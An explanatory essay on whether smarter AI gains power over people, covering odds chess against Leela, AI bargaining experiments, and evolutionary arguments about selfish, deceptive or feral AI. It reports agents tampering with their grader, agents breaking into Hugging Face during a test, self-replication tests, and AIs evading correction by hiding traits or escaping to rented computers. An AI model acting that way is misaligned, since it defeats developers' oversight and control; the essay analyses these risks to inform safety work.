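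Players who started with an extra rook against the chess engine Leela won only when their moves scored at least 97% for accuracy, as measured by another engine. Some lost with 92%. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the Leela bots, estimates that in slow games an international master needs an extra rook for an even match, and a strong grandmaster needs an extra knight.

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, winning by 20 points to 14.

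These versions of Leela do outwit people, in the sense of modelling them. A developer explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the networks learn from hundreds of thousands of games against a program that imitates human play. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler notes that in odds chess, finding the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the engine often has to worsen its position to get winning chances. This works because humans get confused by moves that a perfect opponent would punish.

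The people who won in Jerusalem exchanged pieces until there was little left to calculate and the extra rook decided the game. Time helped too, since Kaufman estimates that humans play rook-odds games about 600 rating points better at the slow pace than in blitz. A less skilled party with more resources should therefore try to make a contest slow and simple. This is a reason to limit an AI's access in advance rather than try to out-argue it, although an AI may have more ways around such limits than a chess engine has.

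### AI agents that bargain

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) also measured what happens when an AI negotiates with a weaker one. In the experiment, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each person about what they wanted, and then the agents haggled without human help. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

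For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is around an eighth of the average price of about $20. Opus agents also closed about two more deals per person. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

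The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant perfectly fair, deals by Opus agents received an average rating of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from all four markets without telling them which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. The market was friendly, with colleagues trading cheap things, and people might look more closely at the price of a house. But a loss of a few dollars would be easy to miss in any market, and such losses add up over thousands of purchases.

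In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate prices for cars, electronics and property. Stronger models generally got better prices, and the choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. Against the weakest model, GPT-3.5, changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for changing the buyer. As with extortion, getting the better of each opponent was not the way to earn the most overall. OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices for itself in both roles but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 made the most money as a seller, over 13 times as much as GPT-3.5, by combining good prices with a reasonable number of sales.

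Greater general ability does not always win a negotiator a larger share of the gains. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), language models acting as seller and buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a price, and only the buyer knew how high demand was likely to be. Swapping the roles of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini shifted the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points in favour of the stronger model. But Qwen3-Max, the most capable Alibaba model in the study, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. The clearest benefit of capability was avoiding blunders. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did.

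Patience mattered far more than which model was bargaining. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side lost by waiting another round, and this explained 90% of the variation in the split that their design could account for. Theory predicts a large effect even between two perfectly rational players. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, if the gains shrink to a fraction d of their value for the proposer and e for the responder with every round of delay, the proposer gets a share of

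(1 − e)/(1 − de)

If both fractions are 0.9, the proposer gets 53%. If the responder's fraction drops to 0.4, the proposer gets 94% without being any cleverer. A company can commit its agent to being patient by changing one number in the agent's instructions. In the experiment, however, the other agent was told that number as a fact. In a real market it would have to decide whether to believe it, which may be why telling agents to be aggressive achieved so little in Project Deal.

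Liang and Xu's agents also had nobody else to trade with. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had alternatives of varying quality, and some had to hurry, but they largely ignored who was in the stronger position. One model ended up at $235,000, the best possible price for the seller, in four of six scenarios. People or AIs that understood their alternatives would probably have done better, so these results may overstate how much haggling skill matters in a market with plenty of choice.

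### Where skill decides

Extortion also gains Ann less if Bob can leave. Suppose Bob could earn 2.5 points a day by trading with somebody else. He would then refuse any extortion factor above about 1.56, and Ann's score would fall from 3.73 to 3.33. If other partners offered him the full 3 points, she could not extort anything. Bob could make this choice without understanding Ann's strategy, by comparing what he earns with her to what he could earn elsewhere.

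Repetition usually helps the more skilful side. A player with a 52% chance of winning each round has about a 90% chance of winning most of 1,001 rounds. Repetition also gives the loser time to learn, but this does not help people who do not realise they are losing, such as those with Haiku agents.

Skill counts for most when the rules are complete, because then neither side can win by doing something outside the game. A chess player, for example, may not unplug the engine. Even so, Leela had to settle for a draw in one of the Jerusalem games because its computer crashed, in a position its human opponent would probably have lost. Most of the power people have over AI systems today comes from outside the game, since they own the computers and can change the rules. But incomplete rules can also favour the cleverer party. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did something the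 designers of their test had not planned for.

For greater intelligence to decide the outcome, the two sides must also have fairly similar resources. In chess, starting a rook ahead was too small an advantage for most of the players in Jerusalem to match a stronger opponent, and starting two knights ahead was about enough for the children. Outside games, nobody knows how much intelligence would make up for the lack of an army or a legal right to own property, and no comparable experiment has measured it.

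Online markets come much closer to these conditions than a struggle over whether to shut an AI down, which might have only one round and no agreed rules. A more intelligent AI should therefore gain an advantage in trade well before it could win such a struggle. Trading could also help it in that struggle, because if it controlled the money it made, it could hire people and rent computers that its developers do not control.

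## Natural selection and the argument for selfish AI

An AI that made a fortune by trading would still need a reason to use the money against people. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that intelligence would not supply one, because intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans want to beat rivals and pile up resources because natural selection, which is a competition, shaped their brains. Pinker sees no reason why an engineered mind should want the same things. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun (2019), in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, similarly argue that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed a survival instinct or the urge to dominate that comes with one.

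A wish to dominate does not follow from intelligence, but evolution is only one way for a system to acquire goals. The OpenAI agents that tried to fool their grader in 2026 did not evolve through competition for mates or territory. Training a system to succeed at tasks can apparently lead to this kind of behaviour without any urge to dominate.

One reason an AI might seek power is that Hinton's two subgoals, survival and power, help with almost any goal. This reasoning is called instrumental convergence. In the Darwinian argument, AIs that gain power will become more common if they leave more copies than the others, even if none of them reasons about power. On this view, Zador and LeCun are factually wrong because AI has started to evolve.

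### Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
2. Retention: later members tend to resemble the earlier ones they come from.
3. Differential fitness: members with different versions of the trait leave different numbers of copies.

These three conditions don't require genes. Web browsers meet them, for example, because browsers differ from one another, each version resembles the last, and people install some far more than others. Internet Explorer lost most of its users to Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

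The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives the size of the change. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version that amounts to

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + E(z′ − z)

Here z is one member's trait, z̄ is the population's average and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one generation. A member's fitness is f, and the average fitness is f̄. Cov(f, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. The average trait among one parent's copies is z′, so z′ − z is how much they differ from the parent. E is the average of this difference over all parents, weighted by how many copies each leaves.

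The covariance term measures selection. The E term measures how the trait changes between parent and copy, through processes such as mutation in animals or retraining in AI.

Suppose half the copies of an AI have weak constraints, so that they will break a rule if they expect to get away with it. They leave 1.2 copies for every 1 that the strictly constrained half leaves. Let z be 1 for a weakly constrained copy and 0 for a strict one, which makes z̄ the share of weakly constrained copies. The average fitness is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05. If copies always match their parents, then

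Δz̄ = 0.05/1.1 ≈ 0.045

The share of weakly constrained copies rises from 50% to 54.5% in one generation. After ten generations, they outnumber strict copies by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to one, and make up about 86% of the total.

Suppose developers correct 10% of the weakly constrained copies in each generation. Starting from 50%, selection adds 4.5 percentage points to their share and correction removes 5.5. The share falls slowly toward 40%, where selection and correction cancel out. If developers correct more than one in six, the weakly constrained type dies out, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.

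Fairly modest correction is enough to overcome a copying advantage as large as 20%, but a larger advantage requires more correction. If weak constraints doubled the number of copies, developers would have to correct more than half of them in every generation.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that selection will beat correction. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

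1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition weakens people's choice over which AIs spread.
3. Natural selection favours selfish behaviour.
4. Kinship and reciprocity, which lead many animals to help each other, will not lead AIs to help people.
5. So the most influential AIs will be selfish, and people will lose control.

Behaviour is selfish in this sense if it helps an agent propagate while harming others, whatever the agent intends. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs of the previous males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. He knows nothing about genes, but a lion that spared the cubs would leave fewer offspring.

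The economist Tyler Cowen was not persuaded by Hendrycks's argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had relied on verbal arguments when biology and economics are full of formal models. Cowen wanted any such model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and that they can reward AIs for good work through contracts like those between owners and managers.

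### Does AI development meet the conditions?

The lineages that Lo and Zhao describe show that AI systems already retain traits from earlier ones. Hendrycks lists copying, modification and imitation as forms of retention. A company can run the same model on thousands of computers, adapt it for a new job, or train a different model to behave like it. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits much of its design and data from earlier models.

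But the fact that something evolves doesn't show that it will seize power. By Hendrycks's own account, languages, musical genres and car designs evolve too. He replies that cars are not agents, and that the danger from AI depends on how intense the selection is. Selection will be intense if there are many varied AIs, if they change quickly and if companies or countries compete hard.

For selection to accumulate, the dangerous trait itself must also pass from one generation to the next. Animals inherit their parents' genes with small, random changes, whereas a developer can change an AI's constraints completely between models. Suppose developers reset the mix in the example to half weak and half strict whenever they train a new generation. The share of weakly constrained copies then rises to 54.5% within each generation and drops back to 50% at the start of the next. The trait might survive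 retraining if, for instance, developers train each model on the outputs of the last one or let the old model design the new one.

### Do people still choose?

Hendrycks describes a company whose AI writes advertisements. People check everything it does at first, but after a year without mistakes they stop, because checking costs money. Later they give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that keep humans in charge are slower and more expensive, so they lose business. The pressure would be stronger in war. Commanders who are certain they will lose without autonomous weapons may well use them despite a 10% chance of losing control of them.

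For this reason he gives little weight to the distinction between natural selection and deliberate human choice. People choose which AIs to run, but when competition is strong enough, they choose the ones that keep them in business.

Cowen's point about pleasing people is a good reply for the early period. People switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because they liked it better. He also doubts that everyone wants a ruthless assistant, since most employers do not look for ruthlessness when hiring.

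Competition also favors different behavior under different rules. Customers, courts and insurers are part of an AI's environment. In self-driving cars, for example, the relatively cautious Waymo has outlasted some less careful rivals. In the numerical example, weakly constrained AIs would lose their advantage if fines and lost customers reduced the number of their copies by a sixth.

One careful developer could not achieve this alone. Suppose developers running half of all copies correct 20% of the weakly constrained ones, and the other developers correct none. If copies spread evenly between the two groups, the average correction rate is 10% and the weakly constrained type settles at 40%, as before. If copies stay within their group, that type dies out among the careful developers and takes over completely among the others. Human choice would matter even less if AIs escaped and reproduced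 without people, as feral animals do.

The claim that competition weakens human choice is a forecast about companies, armies and governments, not a law of evolution. It is plausible, particularly for armies.

### What selection rewards

Hendrycks expects selfish AI mainly because weaker constraints leave more options. An AI with the rule "never break the law" has to pass up every profitable crime, while one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can behave the same way most of the time and commit a crime when it is safe. If the second AI judges the risks well, it should do at least as well as the first, and sometimes better.

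This assumes that nobody treats the two AIs differently beforehand. The house buyer in Schelling's example gained by giving up the option to pay more. Similarly, a company might pay extra for an AI that cannot embezzle, or refuse to deal with one that can. The law-abiding AI would then attract more customers because it has fewer options. This only works if customers can tell the two apart, and an AI that breaks rules only when it is safe to do so will look law-abiding most of the time.

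The definition of selfishness is also broad. Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish when it automates a task and leaves a person without a job, even if it has no idea what a person is. By that standard, a dishwasher that replaces a kitchen worker would be selfish. Selection plausibly favours selfish AI in this sense, but this shows much less about whether AIs will deceive people or take power from them, which would need separate arguments.

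Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that selection pushes AI in nearly the opposite direction. Animals have to keep themselves alive, so evolution gave them drives to find food and defeat competitors. A language model produces answers for other people, and if its electricity failed, it would stop until data centre staff restored the power. Models spread by satisfying their users, and training speeds this up by strengthening the responses that people like. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be useful and submissive. The danger he sees is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with whatever its user believes. Some people have become psychotic or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their delusions or despair.

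Heylighen is probably right about why most people choose a chatbot. But an AI can be useful and submissive to its user while harming other people. A fraudster, for example, would want to run as many copies as possible of an AI that defrauded pensioners on request. Competition between companies could also spread AIs that serve their owners at the public's expense.

Sycophancy also fits Hendrycks's definition of selfishness, because a chatbot that flatters a deluded person keeps that person as a user and so spreads at their expense. Hendrycks and Heylighen both predict that AI will do what gets it copied, but they disagree about whether that will lead it to take power. So far AI has spread mostly because it helps its users, which favours Heylighen, but his argument depends on people continuing to choose which AI gets copied.

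### A formal model

Three years after Cowen asked for a formal model, Harris published one in which humans do the selecting. AIs design their own successors without human control, and people decide how much computing power each design gets. That allocation is the design's fitness.

Average fitness need not rise in such a model, because an AI may design successors worse than itself. A design's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose design A produces three successors, but they and their descendants produce only one each, while design B and all its descendants produce two each. In the first generation A has three descendants and B has two, but in the tenth A still has three and B has 1,024.

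Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level the AIs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed positive chance of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the AI that made it and only ever copies itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness a lineage has already reached, so a bad design cannot undo it.

This would be good news if fitness always matched usefulness to people. Harris also considers what happens when human evaluators decide which AIs to copy and an AI can fool them. He assumes that

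fitness = contribution from real capability + contribution from deception

and that an AI can pass on either quality without the other. Under the same two conditions, evolution then pushes both to their maximum. People get very capable AIs that are also as good as possible at deceiving them. So Cowen is right that AIs will evolve to please people, but they can do this partly by misleading them.

Deception could also defeat the correction in the earlier example. Suppose developers correct 20% of the weakly constrained copies they recognise, which is enough to eliminate them. If 1% of the population is weakly constrained but hides it perfectly, and passes on both traits, that group keeps its 20% advantage over strict copies and would make up half the population after about 25 generations.

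Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of by human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling human evaluators, though he accepts that AIs might still find ways to score well without doing what people want. The agents that tampered with their grader in 2026 show that this problem is serious.

The model supports one part of Hendrycks's case, that selection can favour deception even while people are in charge. It cannot show that people will lose control, because Harris assumes throughout that they allocate the computing power. He also leaves out communication between AIs and any attempt by AIs or people to adapt to each other's behaviour.

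### Fitness and intelligence

Natural selection favours fitness, or success at getting copied, which need not mean greater intelligence. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU computer worm, a short script with no intelligence, spread to millions of computers within days by emailing itself to everyone in its victims' address books.

A model's price can matter more than its intelligence. Suppose a large model completes 95% of a company's tasks at $10 per attempt, and a small one completes 90% at $1 per attempt. For 1,000 tasks, the company pays $10,000 to get 950 done with the large model, or $1,000 to get 900 done with the small one. Unless failures are expensive, it will use the small model.

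A robust design can also beat one that is better but fragile. If one model leaves three modified copies, of which only one works, and another leaves two that both work, the second model spreads faster. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

AI companies compete to build more intelligent models, and customers often pay for them, so intelligence frequently raises an AI's fitness today. But this depends on what people want to buy. The Darwinian argument and the gorilla argument can therefore apply to different AIs. The AI that spreads most may be a cheap, agreeable system that could never outwit a government, while the most intelligent one may exist in only a few copies.

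### Kinship and reciprocity

Animals often help each other even though natural selection shaped them. Hendrycks goes through the main reasons they do and argues that each will fail to protect people from AI, or even make things worse.

The first is kinship. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives spreads when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings r is 1/2, so giving up one offspring pays if the sibling gains more than two. Between an AI and a person r is practically zero, so no benefit to the person is large enough. Between two copies of the same model competing against other models, r is close to 1. Kinship might therefore lead AIs to help one another against people.

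Reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour. If an AI gives up 2 units to help a person, and the person's favour in return is worth 10, the AI gains on average when the chance of getting the favour back is above 20%. If the AI becomes so capable that the person's favour is worth only 1, it loses by helping even if the favour is always returned. Hendrycks expects trade between people and AI to break down for the same reason. He also expects AI-only groups to outcompete groups that include people, once people no longer contribute enough.

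Hendrycks does not rule out that a wiser AI would treat people well because it is the right thing to do, but this would require that reasoning can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that the AI acts on them. An AI might know what is right and not do it, just as many people know they should give more to charity but don't.

He is right that kinship offers people no protection, and probably right that reciprocity would weaken as AI became more capable. But both explain how helping evolves when nobody decides who reproduces. If people decide which AIs to copy, an AI that helps them can gain fitness without being related to them or getting any other favour in return. Dogs are no more closely related to humans than wolves are, but there are hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves, largely because people like having dogs around. In Lo and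 Zhao's model, selection favours helping people in some cases. So the fact that kinship and reciprocity won't protect people is dangerous mainly if they have already lost control over which AIs spread.

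## Domesticated and feral AI

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia and let only the tamest ones reproduce. Within a few generations, some foxes wagged their tails at people and whined for attention. His team later bred another line for aggression, and those foxes snarled and lunged at anyone who came near the cage. Both lines met the conditions for natural selection, but they turned out differently because the breeders chose different foxes to breed.

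The main reply to the Darwinian argument is that what selection produces in AI, as in animals, depends on who decides which variants to copy. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this will make AI selfish. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Blind selection, where nobody chooses, tends to produce animals that fight over food and mates. But people usually kill a dog that bites them, or at least do not breed from it, and many breeds are meek as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks takes his premise about selfishness from blind selection and applies it to AIs that people select.

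### Darwinian spaces

Evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed placing each evolving population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely it resembles a textbook case such as wild rabbits. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they copy themselves without varying, which leaves little for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is also far from the textbook case.

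AI models can change far more between generations than living things usually do. A human baby has about 70 new mutations among some six billion letters of DNA, whereas a developer can change a model's whole design and most of its training data at once. Natural selection builds complex traits, such as eyes, by keeping many small improvements. A lineage that changes in leaps may lose a trait before selection has improved it, so ruthlessness is less likely to build up gradually in AI. A single leap could still produce a dangerous system, but explaining it would not require natural selection.

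Lineages also differ in how much they borrow from each other. A rabbit gets its genes from two parents, but an AI company can use a rival's published technique the next day. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens when lineages borrow this much. That is true of competition between lineages, since a company gains little from an advantage that everyone copies. However, borrowing helps the trait itself spread. For example, bacteria pass resistance genes to other species, which is one reason antibiotics stop working so quickly.

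Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and they can choose among the results even when the changes are random. Darwin distinguished breeders who work towards a plan from people who keep their best animals and change the breed without meaning to. AI companies do both. They deliberately select for high scores on coding tests, but probably none of them set out to make chatbots that flatter people.

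The foresight could also come from an AI that designs its own successors. Boudry and Friederich point out that this would not be blind evolution either, so it need not produce animal-like selfishness. But people would no longer make the choices, and the result would depend on the AI's goals.

### Buyers and bystanders

Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could breed AIs to kill while keeping complete control over which ones it copied.

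Hendrycks worries that competition will take this choice away from people. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has not made other risky technologies more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with a bad record. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal costs helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources, even counting accidents, although some critics expected competition to produce cheap and dangerous reactors.

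Air travel is a favourable case because the people who buy the tickets are also the ones who die in the crashes. Often the harm falls on somebody else. Suppose a careful AI agent earns its owner $100 a day, while a ruthless one earns $110 but costs other people $30. Companies that care only about profit will choose the ruthless agent, and society will gain $80 a day from each one instead of $100. These agents are fully domesticated, because their owners have bred exactly what they wanted. A fine of more than $10 a day on the ruthless agent would make the careful one more profitable.

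A breeder can even produce selfishness by accident. The hen that lays the most eggs in a cage may do so partly by bullying the others, so breeding from the best individual layers can produce aggressive hens. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir bred from the most productive cages instead, and within a few generations the hens laid more eggs and far fewer hens died. A company that ranked its AI agents by their individual profits could similarly favor agents that profit at the others' expense.

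Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI than aviation is, because much of the risk falls on neighbours who may not be customers. Regulators did much to make it safe, and they knew what to look for because a reactor has a limited number of well-understood ways to fail, such as losing its coolant. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can go wrong in far more ways and that its developers understand its inner workings far less well. They reply that neither difference makes selection blind. That is correct, but if regulators can't detect a harm, they can't impose a fine for it, and the ruthless agent keeps its advantage.

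### The 2026 paper on evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more worried analysis in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* quotes their definition of evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". Such systems must meet Lewontin's conditions, and modern AI can do so in some fast ways. For example, developers can pass on an improvement in a small add-on file or merge two models into one. An AI that can search for useful code would not depend on lucky mutations.

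The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which variants spread because they are good at spreading. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

The evidence about ecosystems comes partly from simulations. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how programs competed for memory and processing time in Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Ray's first program was 80 instructions long. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. The hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs began to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs appeared later, followed by cheats that took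 advantage of them.

Tierra shows that cheating can evolve without intelligence or bad intentions once programs reproduce freely. Ray wrote his programs to reproduce freely, however, so Tierra does not show that AI models will start to do so.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also suggest that AI could become one of evolution's "major transitions", like the step from single cells to bodies. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Rob Brooks praises their biology but thinks it is too early to say this, since the trends they cite also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

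The most important proposal in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* is to keep AI reproduction under central human control, which "needs to be absolute and complete" because imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Suppose a million copies of an AI are loose, and one in 10,000 is good at hiding. A clean-up deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of those good at hiding, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 hiders. If the population then grows back to a million in the same proportions, a second clean-up leaves about 950 ordinary copies and 24,000 hiders.

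But if only 100 copies were loose, the first clean-up would have about a 90% chance of deleting them all. So imperfect control can work if people act early. Complete central control would be very hard to impose on models that anyone can download, and it would give enormous power to whoever exercised it.

### The exchange of July 2026

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks it is much further away than the PNAS paper suggests. A shorter version of his argument appeared in PNAS in July 2026, with a reply from the paper's authors.

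They disagree first about how far domestication protects people. Breeding cows for milk does not help them escape, but AI companies select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have become vastly stronger over several decades and are no harder to control. The comparison is weak because skill at chess is useless for anything else. Companies now select for skill at writing code and operating computers, which is much more relevant to escaping. Boudry is more convincing when he says that being able to escape differs from wanting to. But an AI may break out just because doing so helps with a task, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done.

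The PNAS paper also questions whether "breeding" describes a world in which hobbyists, competitors and criminals can all modify and copy a downloadable model. Boudry answers that thousands of independent people bred dogs and crops too, all wanting different things, and he thinks similar variety makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. That depends on how much people's wishes for AI differ. Dog owners wanted everything from lapdogs to sheepdogs, but nearly all software companies want low costs and customers who come back.

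The word "deception" is also disputed. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry explains that a moth with false eyes on its wings does not know it is fooling birds, but the trick helps spread its genes because moths with better eyespots leave more offspring. He argues that a chatbot that lies gets no such benefit and is only continuing a text as a human liar might. He also thinks its goals are unlike an animal's because they are narrow, depend on context and do not come from a drive to survive.

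Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or was trained. They are right that its origin makes little difference to the victim. Boudry also goes too far in saying that an AI's spread never depends on how well it deceives. Flattery can help a chatbot spread, and selection favours deception in Harris's model.

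Müller and colleagues call for immediate regulation on the precautionary principle, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. Boudry objects that this principle does not account for what people lose by going without a technology, and he blames it for deaths from fossil fuels that countries burned instead of using nuclear power. Yet he too would ban the release of self-replicating agents.

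Boudry expects that some AI will go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He compares feral AI to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But feral AI could still cause a disaster without wiping us out. The myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains soon took over, as Boudry would predict, but by then hundreds of millions of rabbits had died.

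### What breeders can miss

Müller and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them only by their behaviour. Boudry accepts this but points out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

They also made some expensive mistakes. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop. Most of the plants carried a trait that breeders liked because it made hybrid seed cheaper to produce, but the trait also left them vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. The weakness did little harm until that strain spread, and then it affected most of the country's maize at once. Copies of a single AI model would share hidden faults in the same way.

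Rare failures are hard to find by testing. If an AI does something disastrous in one task out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing. It would take about 300,000 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. At that rate, an AI that handled ten million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

These figures apply to real use only if systems behave there as they do in the test, and selection can favor systems that don't. Charles Ofria, a co-creator of the digital world Avida, wanted to stop its programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied too quickly. The programs got faster anyway, because some had evolved not to copy themselves at all in the test environment.

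This weakens another of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They say that an AI would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it was already selfish, so selection cannot explain how the selfishness began. Ofria's programs had no hidden motives, but they came to fool him because he removed the programs that failed to. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) raises a similar doubt about keeping evolving AI in isolation until it seems safe.

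Breeders can also select for the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate variants of themselves and keep those an evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator has the wrong target, generating more variants only leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner.

Their model works for plants too. Suppose a fraction p of years are wet, and seeds that sprout early survive only in wet years, while seeds that sprout late survive only in dry ones. If a fraction f of a plant's seeds sprout early, its lineage falls short of the best possible long-run growth rate by

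p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The shortfall is zero when f equals p. Suppose 80% of years are wet, but a breeder believes 60% are and changes f from 70% to 60%. The plants are now perfect by the breeder's standard, but their actual shortfall has grown from about 2.5% to about 9% per generation.

Boudry notes that people still choose the coding tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a newer system in which the test evolves with the agent, getting harder as it improves. People set up this process, but they control less of the selection than a dog breeder does.

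Competition between breeders makes all these problems worse. A company that spends six more months looking for rare failures may lose its customers to one that does not, even if both would prefer that everybody test for longer.

### How close AI is to going feral

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that some AI models could copy themselves from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Anthropic's researchers think small models may be able to spread to cheap internet-connected devices within months. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that these experiments do not show self-replication.

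Even undisputed self-replication would not be enough for feral evolution. The copies would also have to find new computers faster than people shut them down, and they would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherited. There is no public evidence of an AI population doing this outside human control. AI is therefore still domesticated, but this now depends less on AI being unable to copy itself and more on good security and on people not deliberately releasing systems that can.

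A feral AI would start out with the traits its developers gave it, much as feral dogs still wag their tails. Those traits might not last long. If one copy in a million lacked them, and it and its descendants made 20% more copies per generation than the others, they would make up half the population after about 76 generations. That would take dogs more than a century, but software that copied itself once a day would need about 11 weeks.

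Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to tell when a system is approaching this point. They propose checking for five properties:

1. The system can copy itself or start new instances without help.
2. The copies inherit its instructions, memories, tools or code.
3. Something makes the copies differ, such as further training or rewriting their own code.
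4. Something favours certain variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding deletion.
5. The system can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

Rana and Singh would also require developers to record each system's ancestry, and would forbid systems that can acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. These are mostly yes-or-no rules, although the letter calls for measurable thresholds.

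A natural measure would be the average number of lasting copies each escaped copy makes before somebody deletes it. At 0.8, 100 escaped copies will produce about 400 more in total and die out. At 1.2, they will produce about 3,800 copies in the twentieth generation alone. But the average depends on how quickly people find and delete the copies, so developers could not measure it reliably in an isolated test.

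## Competition for the same resources

Every running copy of an AI, escaped or not, uses land, water and energy that people also need. A large enough AI population could therefore harm people much as farmers harm orangutans by clearing their forests.

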